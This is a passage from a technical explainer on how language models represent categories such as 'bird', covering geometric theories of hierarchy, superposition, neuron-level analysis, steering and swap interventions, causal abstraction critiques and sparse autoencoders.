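They tested the theory on the 256,000 unembedding vectors of Gemma-2B. They first whitened the vectors, shifting and rescaling them so that the vocabulary as a whole varies equally in every direction. They took their categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy of meanings, and kept the 593 noun and 364 verb categories with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. For each category, they fitted a vector to 70 percent of the words using a method close to the Fisher discriminant.

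The theory predicts a value of 1 for members of a category and 0 for other words. The held-out 30 percent of the words averaged close to 1 for most noun categories, and random words averaged close to 0. When Park and colleagues shuffled the vectors among the words, the average for the held-out words also fell to about 0. They report similar results for LLaMA-3-8B.

They then calculated what happens to the output when one adds the vector for a contrast between two broad categories:

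| Vector added | Shift in the log-odds of that contrast | Narrower contrast | Shift in its log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant to animal | 5.1 | Mammal to reptile | −0.1 |
| Fluid to solid | 9.8 | Crystal to food | 0.4 |
| Scientist to contestant | 14.4 | Athlete to player | −0.2 |

These are averages over many pairs of words. Individual pairs of a mammal and a reptile vary around their average with a standard deviation of 1.2, enough to multiply or divide the odds by more than three. The shifts are also products of fixed vectors, so they are the same for any input text. The table therefore describes the output vocabulary, and we can learn little from it about how the model processes a sentence about penguins.

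Park and colleagues computed the cosine between each parent category's vector and the vector added to it to get its child's vector. The cosines were close to 0, as the theory requires. They were far from 0 when a randomly chosen category replaced the parent.

### How much of this random vectors would produce

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, reran the analysis on cases where it should have failed. The vector for joy was at right angles to the one for sadness, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Five nonsense categories, each a list of about a hundred unrelated things, formed a simplex just as the animal classes did, and the animal classes also formed one in an untrained model.

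The simplex is the easier result to explain. Any three points that don't lie on a line are the corners of a triangle, and in 2,048 dimensions a few points will almost always be the corners of a simplex, so we learn nothing about the categories from finding one.

Random directions in high dimensions are usually close to perpendicular. Golechha and colleagues point out that the cosine between two random directions in n dimensions averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√n, which is 0.022 in Gemma-2B. They add that whitening brings the token vectors closer to being perpendicular. Suppose it made them all exactly perpendicular, each with length 1. In the authors' six-letter example, a, b and c are "bleggs", and only a is a "lant". With Park and colleagues' scaling, a category's vector is then the average of its members' vectors. The dot product of the blegg vector with itself is 1/3, and so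 is its dot product with the lant vector. The difference between the lant and blegg vectors is therefore perpendicular to the blegg vector, as the theory of hierarchy requires, even though the letters have no assigned meaning.

This result arises because the parent's word list contains the child's. Park and colleagues controlled for this by estimating each category from an independently drawn random 70 percent of its words, so that a child's sample no longer lay inside its parent's. With perpendicular tokens and a child that has half of its parent's members, the expected cosine is then −0.24. Their shuffled vectors moved from zero to about −0.2, while the real ones stayed close to zero. The members of a real category resemble one another, so any large sample of them has nearly the same average.

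The objection explains away the simplexes and the right angles measured on complete word lists, but it does not explain the cosines from separate samples or the success on held-out words. It also does not explain why mammals and birds have similar vectors, since Park and colleagues found that sibling categories became nearly perpendicular after shuffling.

### The hierarchy in word counts

Even a real hierarchy need not be there because the model has a use for it. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, derived the same pattern from how often words appear near each other. Their measure for words i and j is approximately

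M_ij ≈ log(P_ij / (P_i P_j)),

where P_i is the frequency of word i and P_ij is how often the two occur close together. It falls off roughly exponentially with the number of steps between the words in WordNet, so "tree" appears with "plant" more than with "organism".

Word2vec, a method from 2013 that gives each word one fixed vector, in effect builds those vectors from the main eigenvectors of M. For a regular branching tree, Nava and Wyart proved what these eigenvectors must be when M depends only on distance and falls as distance grows. The first depends only on how general a word is. The next has one sign on one main branch and the opposite sign on the other, and later ones divide smaller and smaller branches. Their example has seven words, with "organism" at the top, "plant" and "animal" below it, then "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish". With the exponential curve they fitted, the eigenvalues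 are 3.5 for generality, 2.7 for the split between plants and animals, and 1.8 each for the splits between bird and fish and between flower and tree.

Vectors built from real word counts followed this pattern across many small trees sampled from WordNet. Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors did too, much more closely than a baseline with shuffled words. Nava and Wyart also repeated Park and colleagues' test with separate 70 percent samples, using vectors computed only from the fitted curve, and the cosines were again near zero.

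However, co-occurrence and hidden categories are compatible explanations. In the example of kinds A and B, each of five properties matches its kind with probability 0.9. With the properties coded as +1 and −1, any two have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. The 5-by-5 table of correlations has one large eigenvalue, 3.56, and four small ones of 0.36. The eigenvector for the large eigenvalue weights all five properties equally, and that weighted sum is the evidence for kind A. A method that only counts pairs therefore finds the hidden label's direction, because the label made the properties occur together.

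The 2026 result changes the explanation of the hierarchy, but "bird" still has a vector that works for held-out words. Any method that compresses word counts would produce one too, so the vector is not evidence that the model has a mechanism for reasoning about kinds, or that anything in the model depends on birds being animals. The theory concerns unembedding vectors, which are the same in every sentence, and it leaves out words with several meanings. Nava and Wyart describe extending it to the training of transformers as an open challenge.

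### Circles and other shapes that need several dimensions

Engels and colleagues give a test for which concepts need more than one dimension. They call a representation with several dimensions reducible if, after some rotation, it splits into parts that vary independently or parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude are an example of the first kind of split, and dog breeds could be an example of the second if each breed has its own direction and a dog has only one breed. By this standard, a simplex with points only at its corners is just a set of one-dimensional features.

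A language model can represent a category as a circle, which cannot be split into independent one-dimensional features. Engels and colleagues grouped similar directions in the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders trained on GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and examined the part of the activations that each group accounted for. In both models, one group arranged the days of the week in order around a circle, and another did the same for the months. GPT-2 also had a circle for the years of the twentieth century. Another dimension tracked how strongly the concept was present, so the full shape was closer to a cone.

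If the days are evenly spaced, day k has the coordinates

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7)),

and moving on by a day is a rotation of about 51 degrees. One coordinate is not enough to identify the day. With Monday at k = 0, Tuesday and Sunday both have a first coordinate of 0.62. A linear probe can still pick out any single day. The weighted sum that gives 1 for Tuesday gives 0.62 for Monday and Wednesday and less for the rest, so a threshold of 0.8 works. A straight line cuts a circle into two arcs, so within this plane a linear probe can separate any run of consecutive days, such as the weekend. It cannot separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other four. Someone probing for the days of a class timetable would find nothing, although the model represented every day precisely.

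Engels and colleagues found that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to calculate, for instance, which day falls a given number of days after another. The circles may again come from word counts. Nava and Wyart cite related work that derives circles from how often words occur together when those words differ along a continuous scale, such as the time of year.

Most categories have no obvious cycle, but "bird" would still take up several dimensions if songbirds, waterbirds and flightless birds each had their own direction and those directions had little in common beyond "animal".

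### Across layers and contexts

Park and colleagues' method applies only to the final layer and to single-token words. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, studied earlier layers and multi-token names, such as "Babe Ruth". They treated the step from a child to its parent as a linear map. In "Osaka is part of", the map takes the activation at "Osaka" to the activation for "Japan". They estimated a separate map for each level of each hierarchy by measuring how each entry of the second activation responds to small changes in the first, then averaging over examples.

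Running the map backwards from a parent's activation gives a vector that its children should resemble, so the method can produce a vector for a category without any labelled members. Sakata and colleagues trained on some main branches of a hierarchy and tested on others, such as places in Asia and Africa after training on the other continents. For Llama 3.1 8B, the best-matching vector belonged to the right parent for 72 percent of organisms and 93 percent of organizations, but only 52 percent of research topics. Using the average activation of a parent's children instead gave 44 percent for organisms. Errors could occur at any level. "Dolphin" was matched correctly to the cetaceans, and then to fish instead of mammals, even though the test included only relations the model had answered correctly in a quiz.

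The maps worked best with about 150 to 250 dimensions, in models whose activations have 3,000 to 5,000. Those dimensions cover a whole level of a hierarchy, not one category, and one level of the location data has 263 parents. Each subject area had its own subspace, but the hierarchies had a similar structure within those subspaces. A readout for kinds of organism may therefore fail on kinds of company, even if the model arranges the two alike.

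Context also shifts the activations of a category's members. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) put about a thousand words into a neutral prompt and into five others that asked about the word's category, sensory properties, typical situations, associated feelings or general knowledge. They then measured how each word's activation shifted from the neutral prompt to the others. Across 23 models, the main axis of variation accounted for only 7 to 15 percent of the variance in these shifts, so no single direction describes how words respond to a change of context.

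The shifts are far from random, though. Judging by their reported spread, a word's shift is typically 38 to 50 degrees from the average shift, whereas unrelated directions would be about 90 degrees apart. Concrete words stayed closer to the average direction than abstract ones, and words with many near neighbors in meaning moved less. Both tendencies were weak, with correlations between −0.2 and −0.4. Correcting a probe for the average effect of a new context should therefore help, more reliably for concrete words like "bird" than for abstract ones like "obligation", but should still leave errors for individual words.

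### One unit or many

A direction may correspond to one neuron or involve all of them. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart compared these two extremes, local and distributed codes, in *Distributed Representations* (1986).

A distributed code can represent many more concepts than a local one. A hundred on-off units can represent a hundred concepts if each concept has its own unit, but about 75 million if each concept is a pattern of five active units. However, the distributed code can be ambiguous when two concepts are present at once. If their patterns don't overlap, ten units are active, and 126 different pairs of patterns could have produced them.

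Superposition is a version of this trade with directions in place of on-off patterns. It depends on the fact about random vectors that made right angles such weak evidence of a hierarchy. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions have a typical cosine of 1/√4096, or 1/64. Suppose the activation is a sum of features f_i v_i, where every v_i has length 1, and someone reads feature j by taking the product with its direction:

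v_j · h = f_j + Σ_{i≠j} f_i (v_i · v_j).

The sum on the right is interference. If 50 other features are active with strength 1, it consists of 50 random terms of about ±1/64 each. These partly cancel, so their total has a standard deviation of √50/64, or about 0.11. The reading is then near 1 when the feature is present and near 0 when it is absent, and a threshold of 0.5 separates the two cases almost perfectly.

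| Other features active at once | Noise in the reading | Errors with a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.11 | 3 in a million |
| 200 | 0.22 | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.49 | 16% |

The noise depends on how many features are active and hardly at all on how many the model stores, so a model can store far more features than it has dimensions as long as few are active at once. Storing more features still produces more false readings. With a million stored features, an error rate of three in a million gives about three false readings at every token.

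The same arithmetic shows why single neurons can look meaningless. A random direction for "bird" gives each of the 4,096 neurons a weight of about 1/64. When the text mentions a bird, any one neuron changes by about 0.016, while the 50 other features move it by about 0.11. The signal in that neuron is therefore a seventh of the noise, but it is nine times the noise when all the neurons are combined along the "bird" direction.

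Related features in a real model overlap much more than random directions do. In the invented example of birds and fish, the two vectors have a cosine of 0.69. This interference does not average out, because everything that raises the reading for "fish" also raises the reading for "bird". The superposition hypothesis also allows features with more than one dimension. Engels and colleagues restate it with low-dimensional subspaces, such as the plane containing a circle, that are nearly at right angles to one another.

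### Are single neurons special?

If features were random directions, the choice of axes for describing an activation would not matter. Elhage and colleagues' argument that one could rotate the residual stream without changing the model's behavior also suggests this. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice matters in 12 language models. They call each entry of the residual stream a neuron. For a given target, such as a linguistic property, they chose the neuron that correlated with it best on one set of texts and measured the correlation on another set. Then they rotated the activations at random, which keeps all distances between them, and repeated the procedure with the new axes. They also searched for the rotation that gave the highest correlation.

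One target tests whether a neuron distinguishes a true category from a false one, using 551 pairs of phrases such as "Consider caterpillars, and other insects" and the same phrase ending in "gems". The original neurons did better than the random axes in 10 of the 12 models, by an average of 0.046 in correlation. They also did better at matching the neurons of other language models, with an average correlation of 0.27 against 0.25, and at matching brain scans of people reading the same sentences. But the best rotation did better than the original neurons in all 12 models on every target, usually by a wide margin. The category test also measures whether a phrase fits together, so it doesn't show that any neuron represents insects.

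The advantage of the original axes was close to zero in untrained networks and grew throughout training. Rotating the axes doesn't change the model's behavior, but it would affect the training procedure. De Varda and colleagues suggest that Adam, the usual method for updating weights, may be the cause, because it adjusts the size of each weight's update separately. Searching single neurons is therefore more likely to find the category than searching random directions, though it still misses most of what a well-chosen direction would find.

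### Counting the neurons that carry a category

The number of neurons that carry a category depends on where one draws the line. If a readout gives neuron i the weight w_i, one way to avoid a cut-off is the effective number

n_eff = (Σ w_i²)² / Σ w_i⁴.

The effective number of neurons is 1 if a single neuron has all the weight and n if all n neurons have equal weight. For a random direction it is about n/3, or 1,365 out of 4,096. De Varda and colleagues used a related measure, kurtosis, which is high when a few weights are much larger than the others. If the weights average zero and K is their excess kurtosis, which is 0 for a bell curve, the effective number is n/(K + 3). With 4,096 neurons, a kurtosis of 10 would mean an effective number of about 315, and one of 100 about 40. In every model, the weights were more concentrated on the original neurons than on randomly rotated axes.

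In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) measured the neurons of the MLP layers directly, without fitting a readout. These neurons are more plausible natural units than entries of the residual stream, because the network applies a nonlinear function to each one separately. The model was trained on code, and the concepts were 188 elements of Python. For the element "for", Wilam averaged each neuron's activation over prompts where the word begins a loop and subtracted the average over prompts where it has another role, such as inside a comment. Wilam then divided the difference by the spread of the neuron's activation on ordinary code. The same design would work for "bird", comparing sentences about animals with sentences about badminton.

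Wilam counts the 5 percent of neurons with the largest results as carriers. Because this cut-off is a convention that fixes their number, the more informative figure is their share of the total response, measured by squared values. That share would be 5 percent if all neurons responded equally and 28 percent if the responses were random values from a bell curve. Wilam compares it with the share in an untrained network and repeats the whole measurement with new prompts to check whether the same neurons rank highest. The selection also depends on the baseline, since Wilam found that a coarser definition of a neuron's usual spread picked out different neurons. A statement that "bird" has 200 neurons therefore means little without the cut-off, the comparison texts and a repeat with new prompts.

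### What each form means for a search

| Form of the category | How to look for it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron | Rank neurons by how well each separates held-out kinds | The neuron may also respond to unrelated things |
| One direction | Fit a linear probe | The probe may find "animal" unless the non-members include near misses |
| A subspace | Fit a probe for each subgroup, then compare the directions | One probe finds only part of the category |
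| A curve | Plot average activations in several planes, or fit a small nonlinear readout | A linear probe finds one stretch of the curve |
| No compact form | Test behavior, and fit a separate readout for each kind of text | A readout large enough to succeed may compute the category itself |

The first three forms are nested, since a neuron is a special case of a direction and a direction is a special case of a subspace. A failed search for a neuron therefore does not rule out any of the other forms. If a linear probe works on held-out kinds, searching for single neurons is optional. Starting with the linear probe and checking how concentrated its weights are usually takes the least work. If the probe fails on some subgroups, one can add dimensions until accuracy on held-out kinds stops rising.

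For a category with no compact form, such as the strings of scattered brackets in Yan and colleagues' experiment, it may never stop. A researcher with only the activations would have trouble telling such a category from one whose form nobody had yet thought of.

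## Testing whether the model uses the category

A probe can identify a category perfectly from a model's activations even if the category has no effect on the model's output. Suppose somebody copies a language model and adds one neuron to a middle layer. The neuron's value is +1 when the text is about a bird and −1 otherwise, and no later layer uses it. A probe can then identify birds without error, but the copy's output is identical to the original's for every text. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar thought experiment, with a neuron for the gender of a sentence's subject.

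Training is unlikely to produce such a neuron, but a category can go unused for more ordinary reasons. For instance, the model may predict "nest" directly from "feathers", as Yudkowsky's Network 1 would. To test whether the model uses a category, researchers change the activation and see what happens to the output.

### Adding, erasing and swapping

In each kind of intervention, the researcher runs the model on a text up to a chosen layer, changes the activation h at one or more tokens, and runs the remaining layers. The researcher then compares the output probabilities with those from an unchanged run.

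The simplest change is to add a direction, which researchers call steering:

h ← h + αv.

Here v is the direction for "bird", for instance the difference of means between birds and other animals, and α sets how far to move.

Erasing removes whatever the activation contains along certain directions. If the columns of a matrix V are perpendicular directions of length 1 that together span the category's subspace, then

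h ← h − VVᵀ(h − μ),

where μ is the average activation over many texts. Subtracting μ leaves the category part at its average value. Setting it to zero could produce an activation the model never meets.

Swapping takes the category part from a source text and puts it into a base text:

h_base ← h_base + VVᵀ(h_source − h_base).

These are the results to expect if the model uses the category "bird". The animals are invented because the model may have stored facts about real animals, such as "puffins lay eggs", separately from the category.

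| Intervention | Text | What should change | What should not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add "bird" | A small animal in a garden | Eggs, feathers and nests all become more probable | The garden, the tense, the language |
| Erase "bird" | An animal with a beak and wings | Eggs and nests fall to their level for animals in general | The beak and wings, which the text states |
| Swap in the category part from a text about a robin | A furry animal asleep in a barn | Eggs replace live young | The barn, the sleep |
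| Swap in the category part from a text about a mouse | The same furry animal | Nothing | Everything |

In the example of kinds A and B, when the evidence is balanced, adding 2.2 to the log-odds of A should raise the chance of being A-like from 0.50 to 0.82 for every unseen property at once. Adding 4.4 should raise it to 0.89, and no addition should raise it above 0.90.

The best direction for reading a category can be a poor one to erase. In the invented example with two activation entries, the Fisher discriminant classified texts more accurately than the difference of means. But if we erase the Fisher direction, a new probe trained on what remains is still right 68 percent of the time. If we erase the difference of means instead, what remains has the same distribution for both classes, so no probe can beat chance. This is why it is important to train a new probe after erasing a category,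 to check whether the category can still be read.

### Anthropic's lens

All of these edits need a direction to start from. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study from Anthropic, found directions without using labelled texts. Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to an activation would affect what the model writes. For each layer ℓ they computed

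J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

over 1,000 prompts, all positions t, and all positions t′ from t onwards. The derivative gives the effect of a change at layer ℓ and position t on the final activation at position t′. Multiplying J_ℓ by the unembedding vector of a token, such as "spider", gives a direction in layer ℓ for that token. Averaging over many prompts favors directions that make the model more likely to say "spider" in general, now or later, over those that do so only in one context.

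On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens ranks "spider" highly in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. *J-Space* (2026), an independent explainer, reports a similar result for the small open model Gemma-3-4B, where "spiders" ranked first at layers 22 to 24 of 34.

To test whether the model uses this vector, Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant". The two vectors overlap, so they first solved for the amounts c of each that best account for the activation, and then exchanged the amounts:

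h ← h + V(σ(c) − c),

where the columns of V are the two vectors and σ exchanges the two entries of c. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. In 50 such prompts, each with an unstated intermediate step, the swap produced the matching new answer 54 percent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The model was probably using the animal to work out the number, because swapping the animals took effect earlier than swapping the numbers, by a median of about 17 percent. If the "ant" vector just contained some of the "6" vector, both swaps should have started to take effect at the same depth.

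### One vector, many questions

A category should affect many different predictions, so the test of reuse is the most relevant one for "bird". Gurnee and colleagues made the same swap, such as "France" to "China", in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent. The answers changed to Beijing, Chinese and Asia. They repeated this for 16 questions about countries, months, animals and number words, with 12 swaps per question. The correct new answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials (40 percent), and in 101 when the swap was twice as strong. The swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words.

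Most failures occurred where the original concept's vector was already weak. The model may represent small numbers in a way that the vectors for number words don't capture. So the result is good evidence that some vectors serve several purposes, but a failed swap is poor evidence that the model lacks a shared representation.

In another experiment, the model used a readable concept in some tasks but not in others. The model was given a Spanish passage that never named the language, and the lens showed "Spanish" about equally often whatever the task. Swapping the vector for "Spanish" with the one for "French" changed the model's answer when it had to name the language. When it had to name a famous author, the swap changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But the model still continued the passage in Spanish, and it still detected a French sentence that interrupted the passage.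 These results held across eight passages. To continue the text in Spanish, the model must have used information about the language from somewhere other than the vector the lens had found.

The same could happen with "bird". A model might complete "the robin sat on her" with "nest" because those words often appear together, and use a "bird" vector only when asked what kind of animal a robin is. Anyone who tests the model on only one of these tasks could reach the wrong conclusion about the other.

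Gurnee and colleagues also measured how much of an ordinary probe direction affects the model's answer. They built a difference-of-means probe for each unstated intermediate and split it into a part made of up to 25 lens vectors and a remainder. The lens part held only about 10 to 15 percent of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61 percent of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28 percent. Most of what a probe uses to read a category may therefore have little effect on the answer.

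### A category made of its members

The lens has one vector per token, so it can find "bird" but not a category without a one-word name. It can also show a category through its members. When the model read a list of 80 animals, the lens soon ranked nearly all of them among its top 25 tokens at some middle layer, including those the model had not reached yet. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read ranked that high at a time. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model represents the shared category through the vectors of its members. Such a category would have no variable of its own, but the list experiment does not show that the model uses it as a category.

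In *Signatures of Semantic Search in the Activations of Large Language Models*, Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026) tested something close to this. They asked five models with 2 to 9 billion parameters to name as many animals as they could. Like people, the models named several related animals, such as sea creatures, before moving on to another group. The researchers applied the Jacobian lens to four of the models and found that a label such as "water" became more active before the model switched to water animals. The models also became more likely to leave a group as fewer of its unnamed members remained among the lens's top 25 tokens.

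They then tried to make each model switch to a chosen group, using

h ← h + s·r·d,

where d is a direction of length 1, r is the typical length of an activation at that layer, and s was 0.5 for most models. For d they used either the average of the lens vectors for the group's members or the lens vector for its label. In Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers, the next animal belonged to the chosen group up to 68 percent of the time with the members' average and up to 45 percent with the label. For comparison, without steering the model changed groups at only 29 percent of items, whichever group it changed to.

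The 68 percent is weaker evidence for a category than it looks. It comes from layer 40, where little computation remains and the members' average directly raises the output scores of "shark", "whale" and the rest, so the steering would work even in a model that had no category. The label result is more persuasive because "water" is not an animal and the effect peaked at layer 32. But the vector for "water" may overlap with the one for "shark", since the words occur together. Removing that overlap and steering again would test this. The experiment also measures only which animal comes next, so it doesn't show that the model would change its predictions about an animal's properties.

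### Straight and curved paths

Steering moves an activation in a straight line, which can take it to a point where no natural activation lies. For example, if the days of the week lie on a circle of radius 1, a straight line from Monday to Thursday passes within 0.22 of the centre. Halfway along it, the weighted sums for the seven days all lie between −0.22 and 0.20, whereas at Monday they range from −0.90 to 1. The activation at the halfway point therefore gives the later layers little information about the day, even though both ends of the line are normal activations.

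Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, a study led by the interpretability company Goodfire, compared straight paths with curved ones. They gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, averaged the activations for each answer, and fitted a smooth curve s(u) through the averages, where u is the position along the curve. The two paths between activations h₀ and h₁ are then

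straight: (1 − t)h₀ + t·h₁
curved: s((1 − t)u₀ + t·u₁),

with t running from 0 to 1. On the curved path, the most probable answer moved through the days in order. On the straight path, probability jumped between days that are not neighbors, and sometimes tokens that weren't days at all became more probable than any day.

To measure this, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve to the model's ordinary output probabilities and added up how far the outputs strayed from it along each path:

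| Task | Straight path | Curved path |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters of the alphabet | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

On average, the curved path stayed 2.8 times closer to normal outputs. They also ran the test in reverse, choosing a natural sequence of outputs and searching for activations that would produce it. For days, months and letters, the curve accounted for 75 to 78 percent of the variation in the activations they found, compared with 23 to 42 percent for a straight line. For ages, the curve accounted for only 47 percent and the line for 24 percent.

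Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* shows the same problem in a small model that predicts video frames of a car in a valley. Moving the activation along a curve moved the car smoothly up the hill. Moving it in a straight line garbled the picture, and sometimes the car jumped to another place.

If adding a "bird" direction produces nonsense, the model may still use the category, because the edit may have taken the wrong path. Curved steering is hard to apply to "bird" because Wurgaft and colleagues relied on a known order of days or ages, and kinds of bird have no such order. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) tries to avoid the need for a known order by learning the curved surface from the data without labels. The language-model experiments also changed the answers themselves, at layer 28 of 32 in the four tasks above, rather than an intermediate category that the model uses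 to work out other things.

### How an edit can mislead

An addition can also be too large. Suppose activations have a typical length of 50, and birds and other animals differ by 2 along the bird direction (these numbers are invented). Adding half the typical length moves the activation by 25, more than 12 times the natural difference. Leckie and colleagues had to halve their steering strength for Qwen2.5-7B because larger additions easily disrupted it. It is safer to keep the activation's value along the direction within the range seen in ordinary texts. Adding random directions of the same length helps show whether any disturbance would have the same effect, as Leckie and colleagues did when testing a general direction for switching groups.

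Erasure can fail because the model has a second copy of the category. Later layers can also rebuild what the researcher removed or changed. Gurnee and colleagues guarded against a similar problem by holding the relevant lens coordinates at their original values in every layer. The remainder of the probe then changed only 6 percent of answers, down from 28 percent. The equivalent precaution for erasure is to erase the category at every later layer and token, then check with a new probe that it has not returned.

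An edit can also change a word instead of a category. A direction that promotes only "nest" will raise the probability of "nest" but not of "eggs" or "feathers". If "nest" starts at 0.50, adding 2.2 to its log-odds gives 0.90 and adding 4.4 gives 0.988, compared with 0.82 and 0.89 for kinds A and B. A real model won't follow these numbers exactly, but the effect of changing a category should level off and spread to other properties. Asking questions whose answers do not include the word "bird" also helps.

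Swaps can produce a more surprising error when a difference in a direction the model doesn't use changes one that it does. Suppose an activation contains a number g, which is +1 for birds and −1 for other animals and which the model never uses, and a number n, which makes the next verb plural when it is positive. Both the base text, about a bat, and the source text, about a robin, have n = −1. The edit computes g + 0.25n for each text, subtracts the base's value from the source's to get 2, and adds 2 × (0.5, 2) to the base's (g, n). This changes the base from (−1, −1) to (0, 3), and the verb becomes plural because n is now positive. The swap seems to show that the model uses plural verbs for birds, although it has no such rule.

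*Parasite Features* found a case like this in a real model. It trained edits on Pythia-1B to make feminine subjects take plural verbs and masculine subjects take singular verbs, a rule English doesn't have, and the edits worked. Edits that have to read and write along the same direction worked much less well, although the paper proves that even those can fail under stricter conditions. In the invented example, such an edit could raise n only to 0.

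The paper also examined addition in Llama 3.1 8B, where we might expect to find a variable for carrying the one. It found an edit to two dimensions that usually changed the tens digit correctly. But erasing those dimensions lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, and erasing random dimensions left it at 99.1. The model was probably not using the two dimensions to add, though it might have compensated for their loss. A plot of the activations supported this conclusion, since the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the one that changed the answer. By contrast, for subject-verb agreement, a feature the model does use, the inputs already lay in the regions that produced the corresponding verbs.

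In a 2024 reply that the paper cites, Wu and colleagues argue that such edits can be valid because a genuine representation may lie partly along directions that later layers ignore. That is a fair point, but it doesn't justify attributing to the model a rule it does not follow.

### Matching any network to any algorithm

Researchers use the causal abstraction framework to make the swap test precise. They write down an algorithm with a hidden variable. For example, the algorithm might work out from a text whether an animal is a bird, then use the result to predict the animal's properties. They choose a map φ that turns the network's activations into new coordinates, one or more of which stand for the variable. To make a swap, they apply φ to the base and source activations, exchange those coordinates, and use φ⁻¹ to return to an ordinary activation. If the network's answers after swaps match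 the algorithm's, they conclude that the network implements the algorithm. Probe directions correspond to a linear φ. In distributed alignment search, a common method, researchers train φ to make the answers match.

Agreement of this kind may not show where the variable is. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that locating it requires a stricter definition, which assigns each variable a separate part of the network.

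Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, without limits on φ, any algorithm for a task will pass the test with a perfect match to the network, under certain conditions. The network must solve the task, give every input its own activation at each layer, be able to produce every output from some activation at each layer, and have room to compute the algorithm's steps in order. The set of inputs must also be countable, which is true of texts.

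φ itself can make the swaps produce the right answers. Since every text has its own activation, φ can give each text one coordinate for "bird" and others that identify everything else about it. A swap then creates a new combination, such as the bird coordinate of a robin text with the other coordinates of a bat text. If no real text has this combination, φ⁻¹ can map it to any activation, including one that makes the network give the answer the algorithm requires. The network only has to give each text a different activation and be able to produce each answer.

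This argument doesn't depend on birds being a real category. It would work equally well for an algorithm that first checks whether the animal's name has an odd number of letters, as long as the algorithm still gives the right answers when nobody intervenes.

Sutter and colleagues then showed that such maps can be learned in practice. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm's hidden variable was whether the two names came in the same order in the second sentence as in the first. With a powerful nonlinear φ, the swaps matched the algorithm perfectly in Pythia language models with random, untrained weights. These networks could not do the task, so they did not meet the theorem's conditions. In a small network for comparing pairs of vectors, the match exceeded 80 percent before any training.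 Linear maps came close to a perfect match on the sentence task only in the fully trained model.

### Limiting the map and testing it elsewhere

One reply is to allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues recommend this when there is reason to think the model stores the feature linearly, but they could not give a general rule for choosing between a simple map and an accurate one. The restriction may exclude little in practice. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that, as of August 2025, researchers knew of no pretrained large language model in which a variable with a causal role had a nonlinear representation. But the plural-verb edits in Pythia-1B were linear, so requiring linear maps isn't enough on its own.

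Wurgaft and colleagues propose fitting the map to naturally occurring activations. Their curve passes through the average activations for each day, and they did not adjust it to make the interventions succeed. The result is therefore much less likely to be an artifact of the map, though researchers still have to choose which averages to connect and in what order.

The other main reply is to require that the map work on new cases. Sutter and colleagues' map failed on sentences with names absent from its training data. It had learned something about particular names. Their theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists for a given set of inputs, not that the map will generalize.

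For "bird", a researcher could fit the map on songbirds and mice, using only questions about eggs, and then test it on penguins and bats with questions about nests and feathers. Testing new animals with the same egg questions would not be enough, because a map that had learned to produce the word "eggs" might still pass. The researcher should also repeat the procedure on an untrained copy of the model, as with probes. If the swaps work equally well in the untrained copy, the map is supplying the category.

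## Recovering categories that nobody has labelled

In every test so far, somebody first suspected a category and then collected examples of it. A language model may also group texts in ways that nobody suspects, such as by a type of contract clause that lawyers have no word for. To find such a group, researchers have to search the activations without labels. They must assume something about the form of a category, such as a direction or a tight clump of points, and the search tends to return things of that form whether or not the model uses them. The results are therefore only candidates, and someone still has to read the texts behind each one, guess what they have in common, and test the guess on new texts with probes and interventions.

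### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers most often search with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which assumes that a category is a direction and that each activation is a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The SAE is a small separate network. From an activation h it computes a strength for each of its latents, and it then rebuilds the activation from those strengths:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)
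ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and each column of W_dec is the direction of one latent. Training adjusts the weights to minimize the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ_i z_i.

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction. The second penalizes the total strength of the latents, which pushes most of them to zero on any given token. The columns of W_dec have a fixed length of 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions. Several newer designs control sparsity more directly. TopK keeps only the k largest strengths for each token, BatchTopK keeps the largest strengths across a batch of tokens, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent.

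Researchers name a latent by collecting the texts that activate it most strongly and asking a language model what those texts have in common. They can score the model's description by testing whether it predicts which new texts activate the latent.

### How a "bird" latent loses its penguins

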